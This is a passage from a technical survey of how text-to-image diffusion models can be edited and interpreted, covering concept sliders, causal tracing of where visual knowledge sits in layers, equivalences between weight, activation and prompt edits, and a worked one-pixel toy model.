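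All of these sliders require someone to name an attribute. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, instead start from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and look for the main ways in which the model's images vary. They generate about 5,000 images and compute CLIP vectors for the predicted clean image at each denoising step. Principal component analysis then gives perpendicular directions v_i in CLIP's space. Each direction receives its own LoRA in the cross-attention layers, trained to minimise

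1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i)

where Δφ_i is the change that slider i makes to the CLIP vector of the predicted clean image. Most experiments used SDXL-DMD, a distilled model, which means that further training has adapted SDXL to produce an image in very few steps, here four. The method found 64 directions in under two hours on one graphics card.

Rank-1 LoRAs worked better than higher-rank ones with a fixed training budget. This supports the idea that a very restricted weight change can control an attribute, though higher ranks might catch up with more training.

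One test measured how much of the model's range of artistic styles the sliders could reproduce. The reference images were made with the names of 4,388 artists whose styles SDXL could imitate, according to volunteers. Ten automatically discovered directions matched these images as closely, measured by FID, as 64 concept sliders trained on prompts written with a language model's help. Adding directions improved the match up to about 40. In a user study, people judged the slider images more diverse than images made with artists' names in 54 per cent of comparisons, and more useful in 63 per cent.

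The sliders also restored some of the variety that SDXL-DMD had lost in distillation. A general set of 64 sliders improved its FID from 15.52 to 12.12 on 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, compared with 11.72 for the original SDXL.

The discovered directions depend on an outside network as well as on the diffusion model's own organisation. When Gandikota, Wu and colleagues applied the same procedure directly to the model's predicted clean images, without converting them to CLIP vectors, the resulting sliders changed colour, texture and shape but not meaning. Replacing CLIP with DINO-v2, another image-recognition network, worked about as well. The diffusion model supplied the variety, and its weights could be adjusted to follow the chosen directions, but an outside network was needed to separate meaningful variations from the rest.

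Perpendicular targets in CLIP's space don't guarantee independent effects in the image. Some directions were also hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which named them, labelled one "Black Lab Technician", although the images could equally have shown a scientist.

### Transfer to distilled models

A slider is a set of changes to particular matrices, so it normally works only in the model it was trained for. *Text Slider* notes that sliders for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are incompatible with SDXL and FLUX.1. A slider can also work in distilled versions of its original model, because they have the same layers and start from that model's weights.

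In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained sliders on SDXL and applied them unchanged to four distilled versions. The table gives each slider's percentage increase in CLIP score, so its values are not comparable with the score differences above.

| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (original) | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 |
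| DMD | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 |

Every slider kept a substantial effect in every model. The strength varied most for smiling, from 14.0 to 33.5 per cent. Example images suggest that sliders also transfer in the other direction, from distilled models to SDXL. The exception is LCM, on which the researchers had trouble training any LoRAs.

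Gandikota and Bau conclude that distillation preserves the representation of concepts. A slider's successful transfer between the original and distilled models is better evidence about the network than its success in the model it was trained on. A LoRA responds to particular patterns in a layer's input and adds particular patterns to its output, so it can transfer only if those patterns have roughly the same role after distillation. The result doesn't identify which layers are responsible, because the whole slider is transferred at once. Gandikota and Bau also don't report LPIPS for the transferred edits, so it is unclear whether the edits isolate the attribute as well as before.

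Distillation changes when an image's composition forms. Gandikota and Bau used DreamSim to compare the predicted clean image at each step with the finished one. The distilled models settled the composition in their first step, while SDXL needed about 30 per cent of its steps. Consistent with this, the *SliderSpace* sliders in SDXL-DMD altered the structure of the image when applied from the first step. Skipping that step made the edits more precise but weaker.

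### Sliders without words

For attributes that are hard to put into words, Gandikota and colleagues train the slider on pairs of pictures that differ only in the attribute. The code's instructions ask for about four to six pairs, while the project's website mentions six to eight. With x^A for a face with small eyes and x^B for the same face with large eyes, the training loss is

‖ε_{θ−Δ}(x_t^A, ∅) − ε‖² + ‖ε_{θ+Δ}(x_t^B, ∅) − ε‖²

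Both pictures receive the same noise ε, which the model must predict with the slider at −1 for the first picture and +1 for the second.

The opposite signs make the slider learn the difference between the pictures. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the slider's change Δ is g_B − g_A, where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the ordinary training loss for the two pictures. Features the pictures share, such as the person's hair and the background, contribute about equally to both gradients and largely cancel.

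The researchers could measure eye size directly instead of relying on CLIP. They outlined the eyes with a face-parsing network and computed the relative change in their area.

| Method | Change in eye size | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Image-pair slider | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Textual inversion | 0.81 | 0.21 |

A change of 1.75 means the eyes have 2.75 times their original area, nearly as large an increase as in the training pairs. Textual inversion, which learns a new word, and Custom Diffusion, which also retrains the cross-attention layers, had smaller effects and altered far more of the image. They also picked up accidental features of the training pictures, such as blue eyes and blonde hair.

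Both competing methods learned from a collection of pictures with large eyes, without matching pictures to show what should stay the same. The comparison therefore tests the value of paired pictures at least as much as that of editing weights. Prompt sliders can also learn from image pairs, so they would be a fairer comparison.

Image pairs can also come from another generator. StyleGAN, an older model, has internal units that each control a narrow feature of a face. Gandikota and colleagues picked three units in a version trained on portrait photographs, which controlled the cheekbones, the width of the left side of the face, and the distance between the eyes. They varied each unit, collected the resulting faces, and trained sliders for SDXL on them. In their examples, the sliders reproduced the effects, including on images unlike StyleGAN's portraits. Because the sliders were trained only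 on StyleGAN's pictures, this does not show that SDXL contained matching units.

When the prompt is empty, the text encoder gives the same output for both pictures in a pair, so it cannot supply the contrast that defines these sliders. The earlier objection to prompt-trained sliders therefore does not apply, but it is unclear whether the slider uses features the U-Net already had or adds new ones. A few pairs are enough to enlarge the eyes of people outside those pairs, which favours existing features. So few pictures could hardly teach a network to find eyes in any pose, but they could easily be enough for it to learn which of its existing features to change.

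### Transformers and a light switch

Sliders also work in diffusion transformers, although there is less evidence for this. The project's code supports FLUX.1 only experimentally, and results may be worse than in SDXL. *SliderSpace* shows examples for FLUX Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. *SliderEdit* (2026) trains adapters for FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, which edit an existing picture according to a written instruction. Its simpler training method uses only examples with one instruction each, but the adapters also work when a prompt contains several. A more detailed method that treats the instructions separately isolates each edit better.

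The most instructive recent case concerns a single attribute, whether a lamp is on. Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, trained LoRAs on about 320 pairs of interior pictures, of which about 90 per cent were synthetic. FLUX.1 Kontext predicts a velocity, the direction of travel between noise and image, instead of the noise itself. If v(a) is this prediction with the LoRA at strength a, the method defines the LoRA's direction as

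Δ = (v(+s) − v(−s)) / 2s

Subtracting the two runs removes the original model's own prediction. The training loss asks for correct predictions when the lamp goes on, at strength +s, and when it goes off, at −s. It also penalises

‖Δ_on + Δ_off‖²

so that the LoRA's directions for the two tasks are opposite.

Golenderov and colleagues first measured the direction from the unedited model, as the prompt-based formula does. This gave worse results than using no LoRA. Given "turn on the light", the original model often brightened or redrew the lamp without changing the shadows and reflections in the room, and a prompt-trained slider would have reproduced this error.

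A single LoRA with a reversible sign turned lamps on well, but at negative strength it was much worse at turning them off. Switching a lamp off requires the model to restore shadows and colours that the light had washed out, so the researchers trained a separate LoRA for it. Evidently, an attribute that people see as one dimension can need two different weight changes, which counts against assuming that reversing a direction always produces the opposite edit.

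The researchers give no numbers for these comparisons. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, gave the finished method 1.92 out of 2 for success at turning lamps on. Its score for physical plausibility was only 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 5, though this was still the highest of the five methods. Its overall score, using weightings the researchers chose, was 0.608, against 0.591 for LightLab, a method trained on much more data. The averages could come from as few as 13 test pictures, so this lead is weak evidence that the method is better than LightLab.

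Much of this LoRA's skill probably came from its 320 training pairs. It did poorly on chandeliers with candle-shaped bulbs and on long fluorescent wall lights, neither of which appeared in those pairs. If training had only drawn out general knowledge of lamps already in FLUX.1 Kontext, the LoRA should have handled these unfamiliar fittings better.

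## Which weights hold which visual knowledge

A slider can change age or rust in an image without showing where the model stored its knowledge of them. To find out, researchers have interfered with individual layers of the unedited model and checked whether an attribute disappears or comes back. Most of these experiments test knowledge a model can only have learned from its training data, such as what a Van Gogh painting looks like or who the president of the United States is.

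### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a method from research on language models, to Stable Diffusion. It compares three runs:

1. The clean run generates an image from an ordinary prompt, such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh".
2. The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
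3. The restored run has the same corruption, but one layer receives its activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns in the restored run, the layer counts as causal for style. The researchers measured a layer's effect as the difference between the restored and corrupted images' CLIP scores against the original prompt. To decide which scores were high enough, they asked people to judge images from ten prompts per attribute. They then tested 70 layers of the U-Net and the 12 blocks of the text encoder on larger sets of prompts, including 560 each for style and colour.

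Many layers of the U-Net could restore an attribute, especially in the upsampling half, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer at the bottleneck restored only actions. The other cross-attention layers had little effect, even though the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, restored the attribute, and this was true for all four kinds of attribute.

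These results show which activations carry the information, but not which weights store it. The activations copied into the U-Net already contain the half-finished picture from the clean run, so a layer that merely passes on a Van Gogh would restore the style as well as a layer whose weights produce it. In a further test, Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire prompt embedding, and copying activations at some layers still restored an image close to the original. The copied activations must have supplied the content, since the prompt no longer could.

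The result for the text encoder may also depend on the method. The causal mask lets information restored at the first block spread to all later tokens over the remaining 11 blocks, whereas restoring the last block corrects only one token's embedding. The test is therefore biased towards early blocks, regardless of where the encoder stores its knowledge of the subject.

### Rewriting one matrix

The researchers used the result to edit the model without any training. Their method changes only the output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer. To replace "Van Gogh" with "painting", let k be the matrix's input for the old phrase and v its original output for the new one. With several such pairs, the new matrix W minimises

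Σ_i ‖W k_i − v_i‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

where W′ is the original matrix and λ penalises large changes. The solution is

W = (λW′ + Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) · (λI + Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹

For a single pair, this simplifies to

W = W′ + (v − W′k) kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

The added term has rank 1, so the edit has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA. The edit leaves the output unchanged for any input perpendicular to k. This helps explain why removing Van Gogh's style did little harm to Monet's in the published examples.

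Each edit took less than a second. After the researchers updated the model's president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden and made similar changes, the average CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 for the outdated facts and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for the new ones. The same kind of edit in any of the other 11 blocks had no useful effect. Some weight edits steer a model away from a concept without removing it. This one, for example, leaves in place everything the U-Net has learned about Van Gogh's brushwork.

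### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Causal tracing was less informative in other models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the same single location in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but no single location in SDXL, which has two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5. Only about 5 per cent of SDXL's U-Net layers restored an attribute, and no U-Net layer in DeepFloyd IF restored one strongly.

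They therefore tried a more direct test. They gave most cross-attention layers the ordinary prompt, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", and gave a few adjacent layers a prompt that just asked for a painting. If Van Gogh's style disappeared, those layers must have been needed to bring it into the image. They tried all M − m + 1 ways to choose m adjacent layers from the M cross-attention layers, and looked for the smallest m that changed the CLIP score enough.

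The table gives the first layer of each group. Each group has two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three to five in SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Five people then compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the changed prompt, and confirmed the intended change in 92.58 per cent of cases. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, held visual knowledge in the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. This suggests that fine-tuning on new images does not necessarily move that knowledge, which fits the finding that sliders still work after distillation.

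Cross-attention layers are decisive here but were unimportant in causal tracing. These results are compatible because a layer can be necessary without being sufficient. Causal tracing tests whether one layer is sufficient by restoring it while all the other cross-attention layers still receive a corrupted prompt. Changing the prompt in two layers while the others keep the original tests whether those two are necessary.

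The prompt test shows where the artist's name affects the image features, but it doesn't show that these layers store what a Van Gogh painting looks like. The signal may become brushstrokes mostly in later layers. Basu and colleagues also looked for individual neurons involved in style, ranking the 1,280 neurons in the key and value outputs of the chosen layers by how differently they responded to prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 or 100 weakened the style, but switching off more also reduced image quality, so some of these neurons probably serve other attributes too.

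### Words written in the image

In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025), Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues looked for the layers that determine what words appear in an image, such as on signs and book covers. These words are easier to measure than style because text-recognition software can read them.

For SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, the researchers changed one word of the prompt in one cross-attention layer at a time. This does not work in Stable Diffusion 3, because its blocks keep changing the text tokens. For that model, they generated an image with the new word, stored the text tokens' keys and values in each layer, and then inserted the keys and values from one layer into the run with the original prompt.

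| Model | Layers that control the word | Attention layers tested | Share of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 | 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 | 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 | 24 | 0.23% |

The effect was less concentrated in SDXL, where other layers also responded, than in the other two models.

To check whether these layers affect anything besides the word, the researchers gave them a prompt that changed both the word and the scene. In SDXL, the score for the new word rose from 0.21 to 0.33, and the score for the old word fell from 0.35 to 0.20. The score counts matching letters, so even unrelated words reach about 0.2. The image's CLIP similarity to the original scene hardly changed, from 0.727 to 0.724. In this case, there is good evidence that the layers control the word and have little effect on the rest of the scene.

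The experiment by Staniszewski and colleagues supports the claim that these layers select which word appears, but not their description of these parameters as solely responsible for the text. The experiment changes which word the layers receive, and the rest of the network could still draw it. The weights that encode letter shapes may therefore be elsewhere.

The researchers also trained LoRAs to improve SDXL's spelling, using 74,285 pictures that contain text. A LoRA on all the cross-attention layers improved faster at first, but after 20 epochs its images had become much less varied. A LoRA on the three chosen layers improved steadily and preserved the variety. This is useful in practice, but the difference may be due to the smaller number of trainable values, as with low-rank sliders. Training a LoRA on three randomly chosen layers would better test whether the location matters.

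### Locating artists in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, avoided testing every block by first estimating how much each one transfers from the prompt to the image. For text token j and image position i, the estimate is

‖Σ_h a_{ij}^h · v_j^h · W_o^h‖

The sum runs over the attention heads h, where a is the attention weight, v is the token's value, and W_o is the matrix that produces the head's output. The method averages this quantity over image positions, prompts and seeds, then selects the blocks where the artist's name contributes most. To check the selection, it gives those blocks a neutral prompt. The test set covers 1,108 artists and 171 other subjects, including celebrities, places and animals.

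In PixArt-α, a transformer with 28 blocks, changing the prompt in four blocks was enough to make about 80 per cent of the artists' styles unrecognisable. Picasso's style required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. The 80 per cent figure depends on the researchers' threshold for recognising a style. In a separate test, changing the prompt in six blocks lowered the average style score only from 0.85 to 0.78.

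SANA's response was concentrated in a few of its ten blocks, while PixArt-α's was spread more widely. In FLUX, which has 57 blocks, animals depended on more of the network than celebrities, places or copyrighted characters did.

The estimate is a useful but imperfect guide. Zarei and colleagues compared it with a search of every group of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best group lowered the style score by 0.081, while the six blocks with the highest estimates lowered it by 0.070. Selecting by estimate gave the weaker result even though it allowed blocks from anywhere in the network, not just adjacent ones. A strong signal from the prompt does not guarantee a strong effect on the finished image, as the experiments with Qwen-Image's attention heads also showed.

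### A space made of 65,000 models

All these experiments examine a single trained network. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) compared the weights of about 65,000 networks. They started from the same model, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and fine-tuned each copy to generate a different person. They used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, and restricted the changes to rank-1 LoRAs on the query and value matrices of the cross-attention layers.

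Each person thus corresponds to a list θ of about 100,000 numbers, the entries of all the thin LoRA matrices. Principal component analysis reduced these to 1,000. For attributes such as gender or a beard, the researchers used labels from CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from a model's reduced weights. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the direction n perpendicular to it serves as the edit:

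θ_edit = θ + αn

This edit produces a new model that draws the edited person in every scene, unlike edits that change one image at a time. The 65,000 networks also make it possible to test whether information about a person can be read from the weights, using the classifier as a probe. This test is impossible with a single network because it needs weights that vary from person to person.

The edit is linear in the LoRA matrices, but not in the network's weights. If a layer's LoRA is BA and the edit adds αb to B and αa to A, the layer's new weight change is

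(B + αb)(A + αa) = BA + α(bA + Ba) + α²ba

The middle term depends on the person's own matrices, so the same direction changes the network slightly differently for each person.

Dravid and colleagues compared these edits with adding words to the prompt and with concept sliders trained on text. Each cell gives the similarity to the original person's face (higher is better), then LPIPS, then the change in CLIP score.

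| Attribute | Words in the prompt | Concept slider | Direction among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 / 0.30 / 1.98 | 0.33 / 0.39 / 3.50 | 0.45 / 0.31 / 4.13 |
| Chubby | 0.29 / 0.41 / 1.12 | 0.33 / 0.38 / 2.21 | 0.45 / 0.36 / 2.16 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 / 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.53 / 0.30 / 0.01 | 0.72 / 0.19 / 0.59 |

The new directions preserved the person's identity best in all three cases, but they had the advantage of tens of thousands of labelled examples, while the sliders were trained on contrasting prompts. With more models, the directions for related attributes, such as being male and having a beard, overlapped less. This suggests some entanglement comes from having too few examples rather than from the network itself.

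The method also produced edits for dogs and cars, using 120 models of dog breeds and 197 models of car types. These edits are weaker evidence because a linear classifier can easily overfit so few examples.

The directions describe how networks change when they learn new faces. Like sliders, they do not reveal where the original model stored its knowledge.

### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

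In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, then rewrote the fact at different layers using ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to one matrix.

If the assumption were correct, a fact with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

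Those percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

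Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit is evidence of where a model represents a concept. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. Simple edits worked much better at those heads than at random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to optimise the edits at each location. Optimised edits at 16 random heads were often as good as those at the selected heads, and about as good as fine-tuning all the heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, five each worked as well as the full set, and none of the five had scored well on the probes.

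In diffusion models, an edit can also fail at the layer that stores the fact. In DeepFloyd IF, Basu and colleagues found that changing the prompt at a particular layer altered a fact. The layer varied by fact. It was layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the president of the United States. But rewriting the matrices at those layers failed. The researchers explain that T5 has no causal mask, so tokens after the subject also carry information about it, while their edit used only the subject's last token.

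The results of tracing and editing agree most clearly in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, where both methods succeeded at the first block and failed at the other 11. However, both acted through the subject's last token, and a change made there in a later block has fewer remaining blocks in which to spread, so the agreement may reflect this shared limitation. An edit trained in a later block with access to every token would be a fairer test. An edit can also work without a single storage place. Causal tracing found none in SDXL's text encoders, yet *Text Slider* changed age and smiles with a LoRA there.

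## Rewriting an edit in one place as an edit in another

Editing can succeed where causal tracing finds little, partly because an edit in one place often has the same effect on the output as a different edit elsewhere. Changing the weights can act like shifting the activations, and changing the prompt embedding can act like changing the weights. Short calculations give these equivalent edits and show when the equivalence stops being accurate.

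### Weight changes and activation shifts

Suppose a layer multiplies its features h by a matrix W, and an editor adds the rank-1 matrix b aᵀ to W. The output becomes

(W + b aᵀ) h = Wh + (a · h) b

The edit therefore adds the vector b to the activations, scaled by a · h, which depends on the input. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.5), the edit adds (0, 1) for h = (2, 1), (0, 0.1) for h = (0.2, 1) and (0, −0.5) for h = (−1, 1). A fixed activation shift of (0, 1) would match the edit in the first case, be ten times too strong in the second and have the wrong sign in the third. If the first entry of h were large wherever the image shows a face, the input-dependent edit would act mainly on faces.

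A LoRA of rank r adds r terms of this kind:

BAh = Σ_j (a_j · h) b_j

According to *FreeSliders*, concept sliders modify the query, key, value and output matrices of attention layers. A rank-4 slider on a matrix with 1,280 outputs can only add combinations of four fixed vectors to those outputs, but the combination can change with the position, the step and the image. The layer multiplies the changed queries by the changed keys and applies a softmax, so its output does not change in strict proportion to the slider's strength.

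Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turned LoRAs for language models into fixed activation shifts. If h(x, s) stands for the features that input x produces with the LoRA at strength s, then for small s

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

where the derivative is taken at s = 0. It still depends on x, so they average it over a set of inputs. In the small example above, a · h has an average of 0.4 over the three feature vectors. The fixed shift is then (0, 0.2), which is right for none of them. The approximation also ignores curvature, and the bound on this error grows with s², so doubling the strength can quadruple it. Even so, Kunda and colleagues report that their shifts controlled the models' behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods did.

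An edit to activations can't always be rewritten as a change to weight matrices alone. Adding a fixed vector Δ to the features before a matrix W changes the output by WΔ for every input. A change to W alone can do this only if some vector a gives a · h = 1 for every feature vector h that occurs. Otherwise, the layer also needs a bias, a constant added to its output. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives a theorem for activation shifts that vary with the input. If the network is locally linear, such a shift is equivalent to a restricted LoRA-style change to later matrices together with a bias.

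Some edits have no exact counterpart. Many network blocks add a computed result F(x) to their input x. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequences in a simple case where x is a single number and F(x) = ReLU(x), which is x for positive numbers and zero for negative ones. The unedited block gives x + F(x), which is 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1.

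- A weight edit that rescales F gives x + αF(x). With α = 0, the outputs are 1 and −1.
- An activation edit that rescales the block's whole output gives β(x + F(x)). To produce 1 and −1, it would need β = ½ for the first input and β = 1 for the second.
- With β = 2, the activation edit gives 4 and −2. No choice of α produces these outputs, because the weight edit always leaves −1 unchanged.

In experiments on language models, training both kinds of edit together beat the better of the two alone by up to 3.8 per cent. U-Nets and diffusion transformers also contain blocks that add their output to their input, so the same limits should apply to them.

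### A prompt change as a weight change

In cross-attention, a token with embedding e has the value We, and its key comes from a second matrix in the same way. (Here e is a column, so the matrix stands on the left.) Adding d to the embedding gives W(e + d) = We + Wd, while changing the matrix gives (W + ΔW)e = We + ΔWe. The two edits have the same effect on this token when

Wd = ΔW e

For any d there is a simple solution of rank 1:

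ΔW = W d eᵀ / ‖e‖²

For example, let W multiply the first entry of a vector by 1 and the second by 2, with e = (1, 1) and d = (1, 0). The edited embedding e + d is (2, 1), and its value is (2, 2). The formula gives a ΔW whose rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). The new matrix, W + ΔW, maps the original embedding e to the same value, (1 + 0.5 + 0.5, 2) = (2, 2).

Changing the embedding affects one token in one prompt, but the new matrix applies to every token in every prompt. A token with embedding f receives (e · f) / ‖e‖² times the intended change. This factor is zero for f = (1, −1) and one half for f = (1, 0). Words with embeddings similar to e therefore receive part of the edit.

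Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this correspondence to change Stable Diffusion 1.4's defaults for details that a prompt leaves open. To make roses blue by default, their method takes the prompts "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses" and changes the key and value matrices so that each word of the first prompt produces nearly the keys and values it has in the second. The method edits all 16 cross-attention layers in about 0.4 seconds, using the regularised least-squares solution given earlier for Basu and colleagues' text-encoder edit.

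The evaluation covered 104 edits with 24 seeds per prompt, using CLIP to determine which description each image fitted better. An edit from "a dog" to "a green dog" should also change the results for related prompts such as "a puppy", but not for neighbouring ones such as "a cat".

| Share of images as intended | Unedited model | Edited weights | Attribute written in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
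| The edited prompt | 10.50% | 88.10% | 98.08% |
| Related prompts | 12.33% | 69.04% | 94.72% |
| Neighbouring prompts, which should not change | 90.13% | 68.34% | 90.13% |

The new weights reproduce the longer prompt's effect well for the text the edit was based on and less well for related texts, and they spill over to neighbouring texts, as the factor (e · f) / ‖e‖² would suggest. Some of the loss on the edited prompt occurs because the shorter prompt has no token for "blue", so the method discards that word's row and keeps only its influence on the words after it.

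Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, reduce the spillover by listing concepts to protect. They give the example that making doctors female may also make teachers female. Their matrix minimises

Σ_i ‖Wc_i − v_i‖² + Σ_j ‖Wc_j − W′c_j‖²

where W′ is the original matrix, the c_i are the embeddings to edit, the v_i are their new outputs, and the c_j are the embeddings to protect. In one test they erased some artists from a list of 1,000 and protected the rest. Erasing 100 artists raised FID on ordinary captions only from 14.49 to 15.09, but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40. A likely reason is that the matrix has 768 inputs. It can satisfy independent demands for at most 768 embeddings, so protecting some artists eventually conflicts with erasing others. A prompt edit never meets this limit because each prompt carries its own change.

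Turning a weight change into an embedding change is harder. A single embedding change d would have to satisfy Wd = ΔW e for the key and value matrices of every layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these matrices have 24,960 rows in total, which gives 24,960 equations for the 768 entries of d. An arbitrary weight edit will almost never have a d that satisfies them all, although an edit derived from a prompt change has one by construction.

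A weight edit reproduces a prompt edit exactly for any image if it matches every key and value. Matching the layer's output on one image is not enough, because the output also depends on the queries, which change with the image. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) bases its method on this distinction, computing a weight edit from cross-attention activations recorded during denoising instead of from text embeddings.

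### A one-pixel model

A model of one-pixel images is simple enough to solve completely. Let the training data be +1 (white) with probability p and −1 (black) otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction of the clean pixel from a noisy one is

x̂_0 = tanh(√(α_t) · x_t / (1 − α_t) + β), with β = ½ · log(p / (1 − p))

The first term in the brackets is the evidence from the noisy pixel. The offset β reflects how common white is in the data. For pure noise, α_t is zero, so the first term vanishes and the prediction is 2p − 1 for every seed.

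With DDIM and infinitely many steps, each seed follows a continuous path to its final pixel. In one dimension, two paths cannot cross, because x_t determines the rest of the path in both directions. The sampler therefore preserves the order of the seeds. It also reproduces the proportions in the data, so the highest fraction p of seeds must become white. A seed ends at +1 exactly when it exceeds the (1 − p) quantile of the normal distribution, the value that a fraction p of random draws exceed.

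At p = 0.5 the threshold is 0, and the seed −0.5 gives a black pixel. Raising β from 0 to about 0.83 raises p to 0.84 and lowers the threshold to about −0.99, so the same seed gives a white pixel. The table shows both cases for this seed.

| Image strength √(α_t) | x_t with β = 0 | Predicted pixel | x_t with β = 0.83 | Predicted pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 0.67 |
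| 0.8 | −0.63 | −0.89 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network could compute the offset as

β = β_0 + m · c + Δh

Here β_0 and m are weights, c is a number from the prompt, and Δh is a shift an experimenter adds to the activation inside the tanh. Suppose m is 0.83 and the other three are zero. Setting c to 1 is a prompt change, setting Δh to 0.83 is an activation shift, and setting β_0 to 0.83 is a weight change. All three turn the denoiser into the same function at every step, so a given seed yields the same pixel whichever edit is made. Comparing the images by CLIP score, LPIPS or user study could not distinguish the edits, and a successful edit to β_0 would not show that the model had stored whiteness there.

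Moving the seed from −0.5 to any value above 0 also makes the pixel white, but it replaces only one draw and leaves the model unchanged, so half of all seeds still give white. Raising β changes the result for every seed between −0.99 and 0, about 34 per cent of all draws. Adding 0.99 to every seed could produce the same change, but it would shift their mean from 0 to 0.99. The ideal denoiser handles this shift correctly, but a trained network might not.

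The toy model also shows that small edits can mislead. For the seed −0.5, raising β does not change the finished pixel until β reaches about 0.40, when the pixel flips. An experimenter who tried only β = 0.3 would conclude that the offset does not control the pixel's colour.

Adding a constant inside the tanh changes the prediction by an amount that depends on the evidence term. Raising β by 0.83 raises the predicted pixel by 0.68 when the evidence term is 0, but by only 0.03 when it is 2. An edit that adds a fixed amount to the network's output therefore behaves differently from all three versions of the change in β.

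### Arithmetic on noise predictions

*SEGA* (2023), short for semantic guidance, edits images by adding and subtracting the network's noise predictions. It extends the guidance formula with one term per concept. In simplified form,

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)) + s_e · M(ε_θ(x_t, e) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

where e is the embedding of a concept such as "glasses" and s_e is the strength of the edit. M keeps only the largest entries of the difference, positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. To remove a concept, the method subtracts its term. Starting from "a portrait of a king", subtracting "male" and adding "female" produced a queen.

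Keeping 1 to 5 per cent of the entries, or about 160 to 820 numbers in Stable Diffusion, was enough for most edits. In a test on faces, raters looked for ten attributes that the method had added, and where they agreed, they found the attribute in 95.0 per cent of the images. The rate was over 97 per cent for glasses, smiles and hats but only 82.1 per cent for baldness. When the method added glasses, a smile, curls and a beard together, all four appeared in 90.7 per cent of 55 images. In the examples, a larger s_e gave a broader smile. These results contradict Kwon and colleagues' view that noise predictions are unsuitable for semantic editing.

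However, the resulting vectors work only with the initial noise they were computed for. With that noise, a vector computed for "glasses" on one face also put glasses on faces from other prompts, even on drawings. The vector is tied to particular positions, like the fixed shifts that Kwon and colleagues added to the noise prediction, and different initial noise puts the eyes elsewhere.

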